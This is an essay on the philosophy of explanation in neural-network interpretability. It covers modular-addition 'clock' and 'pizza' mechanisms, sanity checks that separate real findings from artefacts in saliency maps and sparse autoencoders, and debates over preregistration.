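A description can be complete without being correct. Someone who has seen only the face of a wall clock could draw full plans for it, with a pendulum and every gear. A clock built from these plans would keep time, but the actual clock contains a quartz crystal and a battery. The plans are a complete how-possibly explanation. Someone else might say only that something inside the clock vibrates at a steady rate and something else counts the vibrations. This is a sketch, but it is true of the actual clock. Like the person who drew the plans, a programmer could write a program that gives the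 same answers as a network without learning anything about how the network gets them.

Completeness also depends on the level of detail. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while another explains that step by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Williams and colleagues argue that neither level is the true one, and that their relative importance depends on what researchers want to do. The full arithmetic of a network is a complete how-actually account at the lowest level, but it doesn't give people understanding, so completeness alone can't be enough.

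### Gaps, errors and simplifications

In a 2017 book, Catherine Elgin treats understanding as a grasp of a whole subject, which includes knowing how to use what one has grasped. On her account, understanding can improve gradually, and some of the claims behind it can be false. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely assumes that molecules have no size and don't attract each other. The assumption still lets people see how pressure depends on temperature, and the error is too small to matter for many purposes.

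Henk de Regt also ties understanding to ability. According to Boge's summary in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, de Regt holds that understanding a theory means being able to use it, and that understanding a phenomenon means having an adequate explanation based on a theory one understands. One sign of this ability is that scientists can see roughly what the theory implies without an exact calculation.

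Kareem Khalifa also allows degrees of understanding but sets a stricter condition for having any. He holds that people understand why something happens only if they accept an explanation that is at least approximately correct. Their understanding improves as they learn more of the correct explanations and as their grasp of those explanations becomes closer to scientific knowledge, which requires comparing an explanation with its rivals.

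On all three accounts, someone can understand a network partly. The wildlife team knows that missing colour causes most of the night failures, but not which units detect colour or why training produced them. The team can use what it knows, for instance by putting lamps at the camera sites, which is what Elgin and de Regt care about. The explanation also seems correct as far as it goes, so it meets Khalifa's condition.

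The accounts are more likely to disagree about mistaken explanations. Before 2018, many researchers believed that batch normalisation works by reducing internal covariate shift. They could reason with this idea, and it fitted what they had seen. De Regt's emphasis on use allows that they understood something. In Khalifa's account, if the idea wasn't even approximately correct, they only thought they understood why the method worked. Khalifa's verdict seems better here, because anyone who trusted the explanation would have wrongly predicted the result of adding noise.

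Deliberate simplifications are harder to judge. The linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied leave out the function σ, so their theory is false of nearly every real network. Elgin can say that this doesn't matter as long as the theory is used for plateaus in training, where linear and real networks often differ little. Khalifa would have to say that researchers understand real networks through the theory only to the extent that they know what it gets right about them. In practice, both answers require someone to check how far the simplification holds.

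### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Scientists also use networks to study other things, such as proteins, and philosophers disagree about whether scientists need to understand the network first. Emily Sullivan argued that they often don't. According to Boge and Mosig, she thinks the usual obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of good evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

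Sullivan's main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Households of two groups live on a grid, and each one moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even when the households would accept being in a minority, the grid tends to separate into blocks made up mostly of one group. People can learn from this model without reading its code. But unless they have evidence that real people choose homes in a similar way, the model offers only a how-possibly explanation of segregation in real cities.

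Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. A network may help scientists understand a subject as a whole, but to understand why something happens, they need an explanation, which an opaque network doesn't provide. Boge and Mosig make a similar point using AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Plenty of high-quality evidence links its predictions to real proteins. Biologists know much more about protein shapes because of it, but they haven't learned from it how or why a protein folds.

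AlphaFold2 also differs from Schelling's model in what is hidden. Everyone who uses Schelling's model knows the rule that the households follow, and that rule explains the result. Only the code that implements the rule is hidden. With AlphaFold2, nobody knows the rule. Sullivan is right that people can ignore a model's implementation, but in a neural network it is often unclear which parts are implementation and which parts matter to the explanation.

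Boge and Mosig accept that scientists need to know which features a network relies on, but not that they need to know how it behaves in general. Boge describes two ways such knowledge could help. Scientists might learn the network's method and apply it themselves, or they might find out which variables it uses and build an explanatory model that makes the same predictions. Physicists have tried the second approach, though on data they understood well. If this works on harder problems, a very incomplete explanation of a network could lead to a good explanation of the phenomenon it predicts.

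### What makes one explanation better than another

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes four requirements for explanations of the network itself. The explanation must concern the model and not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks a chatbot's next word from the model's probabilities. It must refer to things that exist in the model. It must trace the chain of causes from input to output without gaps. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning that it can be tested.

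By this definition, the colour hypothesis isn't yet an explanation in mechanistic interpretability, because it describes no steps inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to distinguish one kind of research, not to dismiss other explanations as useless. They also want to measure how well an explanation matches the model, and they call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the real ones. A program that matches the model's answers but not its activations has only behavioural faithfulness.

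Applied strictly, the third requirement would exclude every mechanism sketch. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people always interpret a network at some level of precision, and that the right level depends on their goals. Someone who must guarantee that a system is safe needs more detail than someone who wants to steer it roughly. An omission may therefore count as a gap at one level of precision but not at another, which makes the requirement less strict than it sounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assume, as a conjecture, that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. Lillicrap and Kording doubt this for many tasks.

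When two explanations both qualify, researchers have to choose between them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science to list properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true.

| Virtue | What it means for an explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The data already collected are probable if the explanation is true |
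| Precision | It makes a few outcomes probable and the others improbable |
| Prior probability | It is probable given what researchers already knew |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for several observations together better than separately |
| Unification | It would do the same for observations that researchers might make |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | It has few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates it |
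| Fruitfulness | Data that nobody had when proposing it are probable if it is true |
| Falsifiability | It has clear, testable predictions |
| Being hard to vary | No small change improves its fit by more than it adds in complexity |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws or principles about networks |

They define most of these with formulas. For two observations x₁ and x₂, co-explanation is

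log [P(x₁ and x₂) / (P(x₁) P(x₂))]

where each probability assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose a classifier fails at two camera sites. Under one explanation, each failure has a probability of 0.5, and both together have a probability of 0.45. If the failures were unrelated, both would occur with a probability of only 0.25. With natural logarithms, the explanation scores log(0.45/0.25), about 0.59, and one that treats the failures as separate accidents scores zero.

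Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary when choosing between explanations. Jeffares and van der Schaar's prime-number theory is too easy to vary, since one could probably count odd weights instead of prime ones and fit the same curves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also find that common interpretability methods neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and lawfulness. The last three concern how an explanation connects different observations or cases.

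The virtues are harder to measure than the formulas make them look. To calculate any of these probabilities for an explanation written in English, somebody has to decide what the explanation implies about each activation, and two careful people might decide differently. The list is still useful for identifying what an explanation lacks. Completeness is not one of the virtues, so a sketch can have most of them.

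### A network that learned to add

One of the most thorough explanations of a trained network concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 is 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this. A transformer is the kind of network used in chatbots, and its attention step combines information from different places in the input. This one had a single attention layer, followed by a layer of 512 ordinary units. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. This delay is called grokking,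 and it is one of the puzzles that Jeffares and van der Schaar discussed.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network was doing. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the two points according to a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

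This amounts to adding the two angles. For every possible answer c, the network then calculates the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is k(a + b − c)/113 turns. Because 113 is prime and doesn't divide k, this is a whole number only if 113 divides a + b − c. Exactly one c from 0 to 112 satisfies that, and it is the correct answer. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is exactly k turns.

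With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. If k is 14, the answer 45 scores 0.9985 for the same sum. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer 45 scores only about 1.4.

The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues then tested it with ablations, which remove or replace part of a network to see whether the part matters. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while removing all the others reduced it by 70%. In the layer of 512 units, ten directions carried the cosines and sines of a + b. Removing those directions raised the error to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Keeping only those directions halved the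 original error. Replacing 433 of the units with simple formulas based on sines and cosines raised the error by only 3% and didn't change accuracy.

These tests could easily have failed, so they are strong evidence that the network relies on the five frequencies. But the cleaned-up version had a lower error than the real network because it left out small irregularities, so it is not an exact copy. The formula is therefore an unusually accurate example of the kind of idealisation Elgin has in mind.

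Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to explain grokking. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For about 1,400 passes, it memorised the pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the general method, but its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Finally, it dropped the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The training procedure penalised large weights, which favoured the general method because it needed smaller weights overall. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks didn't grok. The explanation was fruitful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, but Nanda and colleagues couldn't use it to predict when the jump would come.

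Nanda and colleagues claimed to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) identifies a gap in their explanation. They showed that the layer of 512 units outputs the right sines and cosines, but not how it produces them. These units can only add up their inputs and replace negative results with zero, so it isn't obvious how they approximate a product. In Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms, even this explanation was a sketch at that step.

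### Other networks that add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many similar networks to add modulo 59. They used the name "clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. When they fixed the attention step so that it treated all inputs alike, the network still put the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but it seemed to use a different method, which they called the "pizza".

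The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 12 and 2 add up to 2, as do 11 and 3, and both midpoints lie on the line from the centre towards 1. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre itself, which is on every line. The score for an answer c is

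|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza formula is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. For each of the network's three main circles, this formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. With only those three circles, the pizza network still got 91.4% of the sums right, because each circle works for some pairs of numbers on which others fail.

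Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention step could contribute. As attention increased, the clock replaced the pizza quite suddenly, and wider networks needed more attention for this to happen. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the single-layer networks that learned the task put the numbers on circles, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some arranged them along a line or a twisted curve. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have come close. Even so, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) seems to overstate the evidence in calling the circle a robust regularity across studies that include this one.

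An explanation can be nearly complete for one model without being a theory of others. Nanda and colleagues' explanation predicted almost everything about the network they had studied, and they had found similar results in other transformers with trained attention. But it didn't cover which method a different design would learn, so it didn't predict any of these findings, and the pizza method didn't refute it.

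More recent work suggests that the two methods may not be so different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the units that used the same frequency and examined the values entering each group. A clock should have produced a ring, but in both networks the values filled a flat disc, as expected from the pizza method. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. In Craver's terms, they demote it to a how-possibly explanation. However, the two networks aren't identical, because their scores responded to the inputs in measurably different ways.

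McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had earlier proposed a more abstract description that covers both methods, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For instance, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and the right answer is the only number in every group. In the earlier example, k = 14 barely separates 37 from 45, but other frequencies do.

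McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the prediction fitted the clock, pizza and simpler networks they trained. They compare their description to a search procedure that programmers can write in several ways. Whether the clock and the pizza count as one explanation or two therefore depends on the level of detail. Some differences remain even under the shared description, because simple networks with one hidden layer and no trained representation of the numbers use all the available frequencies, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113.

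The explanation may also extend to other tasks. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found solutions that used all the frequencies, which suggested that multiplication needed a different algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which analyses a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, argues that researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 113, every number except zero is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, as in 9 × 81 = 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶. If researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network appears to be doing addition again.

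If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, people who accepted the clock explanation in 2023 were correct about how the network represents numbers and why the right answer scores highest, but mistaken about how it combines the two inputs. Khalifa could say that they understood the beginning and end of the process but not the middle. For Elgin, how much the mistake matters would depend on their purpose. Someone removing frequencies from the final scores would hardly notice it, but someone trying to alter the attention step could easily go wrong.

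## Whether exploratory findings can be told from artefacts

Even the thoroughly tested clock formula may be wrong about one step of the network's method. Most exploratory findings rest on much less evidence, often only a picture or a list of words that seems to make sense. Such a pattern may be a coincidence, which researchers will sometimes find if they look in enough places. It may also be an artefact, produced by the method of study rather than by the network. Researchers can catch most coincidences by checking fresh data, but they catch few artefacts this way, and artefacts seem to have caused more trouble in interpretability.

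### False alarms in a long search

Suppose the wildlife team checks twenty properties of its photographs, such as grain, time of day and camera height, to see whether any of them goes with errors. Each check uses the common 5% threshold, so a property that has nothing to do with the errors still passes one time in twenty. If none of the properties matters and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

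1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. If the team divides 5% by twenty and uses 0.25%, the chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5%, though the team will also miss more real effects.

Neuroscientists demonstrated the problem in 2009 with a dead salmon, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts. They put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested a great many small volumes of the brain without correcting for their number.

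A different calculation shows how much to trust a finding that passes a test. Suppose a team has 100 candidate explanations, 10 of them true, and a test that passes 80% of true explanations and 5% of false ones. On average, 8 true explanations and 4.5 false ones pass, so 36% of those that pass are false. A second independent test with the same pass rates leaves 6.4 true explanations and about 0.2 false ones, which lowers the false share to about 3%.

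These figures depend heavily on what share of the candidates are true. If only 1 in 100 is true, which may be more realistic for early exploration, 86% of the candidates that pass one test are false, as are 28% of those that pass two.

Rubin (2017), a psychologist, thinks that the risk of a false alarm depends on how many times researchers tested the same null hypothesis (the claim that there is no effect), not on how many hypotheses they examined. If the wildlife team tested grain once and claims only that grain matters, its risk of a false alarm on that claim is 5%, whatever else it tested. He is right about that single claim, but the team would have reported any of the twenty properties that passed. A reader who hears only about grain therefore needs to know that there was a 64% chance of at least one property passing even if none mattered.

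*Glymour at the PSA* (2016), a blog post introducing a talk in which the philosopher Clark Glymour defended exploratory research, criticises the use of power in calculations like the one with 100 candidates, because "no effect" and the proposed effect aren't the only possibilities. This matters a lot for neural networks. A false explanation may pass because the method produces the expected pattern every time, and then it will pass again on fresh data. If all 4.5 false survivors pass the second test for this reason, they make up 41% of the remaining candidates, slightly more than before that test.

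### Saliency maps of untrained networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps, then a popular way to explain image classifiers, depended on what a network had learned. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the network's score for an answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values at each layer while working back from the answer to the pixels.

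Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, until every layer was random. They redrew the saliency maps as they went. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explained how the trained network recognised one should have changed a great deal.

The plain gradient map changed, and so did the maps from a method called GradCAM. The guided backpropagation maps did not change no matter how many layers were random, and neither did the maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. The unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network or training data.

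Two other methods, integrated gradients and one that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, still produced a recognisable bird after several blocks of layers were randomised. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, had stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, and anyone judging by eye would have missed this.

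The multiplication explains much of the resemblance. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0. If the pixels in a small patch are 0, 0 and 1, and their gradients are g₁, g₂ and g₃, the map shows 0, 0 and g₃. The background stays blank and the digit stands out, whatever the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on pictures whose labels they had shuffled. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. The guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. If a map of a medical scan looks much the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

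Whether guided backpropagation passed depended on the pictures used to test it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), researchers built tasks in which each picture held several objects and only one determined the label, so they knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different for a random network. The plain gradient passed too, so these tests gave no reason to prefer either method. The two sets of results are compatible because, when a photograph contains a single bird, a method that traces objects and a method that finds what the network used will highlight the same thing.

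Researchers still run the 2018 test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of an image classifier, found that its saliency maps changed substantially, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can't establish that much, because a map could depend on the weights and still misrepresent the reasons for the network's output.

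### Features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question, since their features might come from the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models and three kinds of untrained model: one with every weight random, one in which only the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input and output) kept their trained values, and one exactly as it stood before training.

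Researchers needed a way to score thousands of features without examining each one themselves. They gave a large language model passages that activated a feature, and it wrote a short description of the feature. It then received new passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to predict whether the feature responded to those tokens. If its predictions were accurate, the description was probably good, and researchers usually take that to mean the feature is interpretable.

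In many settings, the untrained models scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was clearest in the small models and narrowed in the largest. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell to about chance, which shows that the scoring method can detect an absence of structure, and that the untrained models had structure they hadn't learned.

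The algebra suggests one place it could come from. Suppose the input to a layer is already the kind of sum that a sparse autoencoder looks for, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with few strengths above zero. Multiplying it by a table of random weights W gives

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

A random linear layer changes the directions of the features in its input but keeps their strengths, so whatever made each feature meaningful is still there. Language is plausibly sparse to begin with, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random layers with a nonlinearity can make activations look sparser than their inputs. They left open whether this effect matters more than the sparsity already present in language.

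Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it stayed low, so their features mostly responded to one token or a few. Such features can score highly without any learning, because a description like "responds to the word 'court'" is easy to write and check.

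The result from Heap and colleagues counts against using a high average score as proof that a feature came from training. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. They also allow that an autoencoder might be describing a random network correctly, since passing on the structure of the text is a simple kind of computation.

### Autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has a decoder, which holds the directions, and an encoder, which decides how active each direction is. In one version, Korznikov and colleagues fixed every direction at a random value and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder. In a third, the directions could move during training, but only while their cosine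 similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

They expected fully trained autoencoders to do much better if the usual measures give higher scores to real features. The third version did nearly as well as full training on every measure. In one comparison it accounted for 79% of the variation in the activations, against 85% for full training, and in another its features had an average interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90.

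The nearly random autoencoder also did well on a test that involves changing the model. The researchers replaced some of the autoencoder's strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checked whether the model's output now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there. The nearly random autoencoder scored 0.73 and the fully trained one scored 0.72.

However, the phrase "nearly random" understates how much the third version can learn. A direction constrained to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in the main model studied, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions.

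The versions with completely fixed parts are a cleaner test, and they did worse. With fixed directions, the autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and scored about 0.6 on changing facts. It matched full training in one comparison of how well single features could pick out concepts such as sentiment, where both scored 0.70. So these measures respond to learning, but some only weakly, and a good score on its own is weak evidence of learning. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

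### A score to beat

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and several colleagues turn comparisons like these into a general test. They call a finding a dead salmon if the full method of analysis returns an explanation even for a system that is known to contain nothing relevant. To guard against this, researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and calculate

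p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the 5% threshold.

They tried the test on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. One set classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT, although the results trended upward in the later layers.

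In a similar test on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers may still hold information about grammar, because a token's identity already reveals a good deal about its part of speech, and random layers preserve that information. A comparison with guessing therefore can't separate what the network computes from what was already in its input.

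The third experiment separates the two more clearly. Earlier researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and suggested that such models contain a map of the world. In a small Pythia model, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. Probes on the last trained layers were clearly more accurate than those on the last random ones, so training added some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

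What the test can show depends on which weights are random. A network with entirely random weights tests whether training made any difference at all, while one that keeps its trained embeddings, as in the geography experiment, tests whether the later layers added anything. Researchers can also rotate the activations at random or shuffle the labels, which requires no retraining and takes very little compute even for a large model.

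### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

A finding can outperform every random network and still be only one of many that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks so small that they could list nearly all the explanations. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

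A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It might check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case in which both are. It might instead check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. An explanation of the network should identify which steps it uses and which units carry them out.

Researchers often start by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can perform the task by itself. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its units as logical steps, such as AND or OR, that matched the units' activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

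Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that might implement it. They test a match by copying a unit's activation from one run of the network into another and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. This test is stricter because it intervenes on the working network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms' steps and parts of the network, including some for each algorithm.

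As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

It isn't clear how far this applies to useful models. When a network had to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large models also do many things at once, so they may have fewer explanations too. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

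Many of these explanations pass only because the test is weak. Suppose a network has two identical paths from input to output, and either is enough to produce the right answer. If researchers delete everything except the left path, the network still works, so the left path counts as a complete explanation, and by the same test so does the right. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But if only the left path mattered, removing it from the intact network would make the network fail, and it doesn't. A few extra interventions rule out both explanations and leave the correct one, that either path is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a similar case.

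Méloux and colleagues ask whether a single explanation is necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion using either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict the XOR network's answers could likewise use any of the 85 circuits. The comparison is weaker for an engineer who wants to repair the network, because the units to change often depend on which circuit the engineer uses.

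### What other checks can catch

Comparing a trained network with random networks reveals patterns that would appear without any training, but it can't establish that an explanation of the trained network is right, as the XOR example shows. Most of the other common checks also detect one kind of error but miss another.

Fresh data is the best protection against coincidence and against choosing only the most striking examples. It doesn't help when the method itself produces the pattern. Guided backpropagation, for example, will outline the bird in each new image just as clearly as in the earlier ones.

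Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that a network uses a piece of information rather than merely containing it. But interventions have their own artefacts. When researchers remove part of a language model, other parts sometimes compensate, so an important part can look unimportant. Replacing activations can also make an unimportant part look important by switching on a path that the network doesn't normally use. And since even an autoencoder with heavily restricted directions could be used to make a model place Paris in Japan, a successful edit doesn't prove that the features behind it are the model's own.

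Testing rival explanations helps with some of this, as it did for colour and darkness in the wildlife photographs, but researchers can only test rivals that somebody has thought of. An untrained network lets them test many rivals at once, because they can find out that the text or the method produced a feature without knowing exactly how.

The most direct check is to try a method on something whose workings are already known. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover them. Some directions were common and others rare, as seems to happen in real models. All four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but the best found only 43% of the true directions, and the other three found 7 to 9%, mostly the common ones. Someone who didn't already know the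 true directions could not have detected this failure from the 71% figure.

The result of such a test depends on how realistic the artificial case is. When every direction was equally common, the best autoencoder found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none. Heap and colleagues, using different artificial data, found that an ordinary autoencoder could recover the true directions almost perfectly if they set its sparsity penalty well. Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier tests usually had far fewer directions relative to the size of the activations, which makes the problem easier. They also say that a more realistic test, in which features tend to occur together, could only be harder. That seems likely, but it is a guess about real networks, because nobody knows their true features.

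### Preregistration and its critics

None of these checks shows how many analyses a team tried before it found one that worked. Preregistration is meant to address this by having researchers publish their plan in advance, as Lange and colleagues recommend, so that readers can compare it with the final paper. Psychologists adopted preregistration after many well-known results failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes it among the practices that could help interpretability build on earlier results. But preregistration does not protect against artefacts, since a team could have correctly predicted in its plan that guided backpropagation would outline the bird.

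Supporters of preregistration often say that exploratory results should count for less than confirmatory ones. Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, disagree. They accept the underlying principle that a result can't support a hypothesis if the case for the hypothesis already relies on that result. But they argue that readers can detect this circularity by checking whether the result is among the reasons given for the hypothesis, without knowing whether the result or the hypothesis came first.

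By this standard, researchers can properly test a hypothesis they thought of halfway through a study, for example by using one result to form it and a different result to test it. Nanda and colleagues did something like this when they tested their modular-addition formula by removing frequencies. The case for the formula didn't rely on the outcome of the removals, so the removals could support it no matter when the researchers planned them.

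Researchers might also derive a hypothesis from older theory and evidence after seeing the result it predicts. Rubin and Donkin allow this even if the result prompted the derivation, as long as the derivation doesn't use the result. For example, the equations for linear networks imply plateaus in training whether or not the person solving them has already seen some.

This is the weaker part of Rubin and Donkin's case. A researcher who knows the result can try one theory after another until something fits, and the finished derivation won't show how many were discarded. This is the same problem as with the twenty checks. They reply that a derivation from poor premises will be rejected when people compare it with better explanations. That will often happen, but only if somebody proposes a better explanation.

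Rubin and Donkin also list advantages of unplanned tests. People who have publicly committed themselves to a plan may stick to it when they shouldn't, and people who have publicly predicted a result have more reason to fake it. Readers may also credit a theory for a researcher's lucky guess. Rubin and Donkin admit that nobody has measured how much these biases affect scientists.

Rubin and Donkin's example of a change of plan is more persuasive. A psychologist preregisters a study using a five-question scale of self-esteem, then discovers that a badly worded fourth question has made the scale unreliable. The planned analysis uses all five questions, and an unplanned one leaves out the fourth. If the two disagree about whether men or women have higher self-esteem, the unplanned analysis deserves more trust. They claim only that this can happen, not that exploratory tests are usually better.

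Their argument applies especially well to small neural networks, because another independent result is easy to get. A psychologist may need months to recruit new volunteers, but the wildlife team can retrain its classifier from ten new random starting points overnight and repeat the colour test the next morning on photographs it has never used. After that, it hardly matters whether the team formed the colour hypothesis before or after seeing the first results. Reviewers can also suggest unplanned tests, and run them themselves if the team has published its weights.

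Large language models are a harder case because few researchers can afford to train even one again from scratch. They can easily test a model on new text, so they may know that a feature reappears there without knowing whether it would appear in a second model trained in the same way.

Quick experiments also make it easier to search for a result without disclosing the search. Somebody who runs 100 ablations in an afternoon can expect about five false alarms at the 5% threshold, and could write a paper about only those five. An automatic log of every experiment would show readers how many were run, and would restrict researchers less than having to write a plan in advance.

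## Whether exploration leads to theory

An exploratory finding can pass every check for coincidences and artefacts and still be an isolated fact. Defenders of exploration nevertheless think good observations will eventually give theorists the concepts and regularities they need, as Kepler's laws did for Newton. Deep learning now has a few cases that bear on this. Theorists explained much of one surprising pattern, the edge of stability, within a few years of its discovery. Scaling laws guided very large investments although nobody could explain why they held. The information bottleneck began as a theory, and the critical experiments came afterwards.

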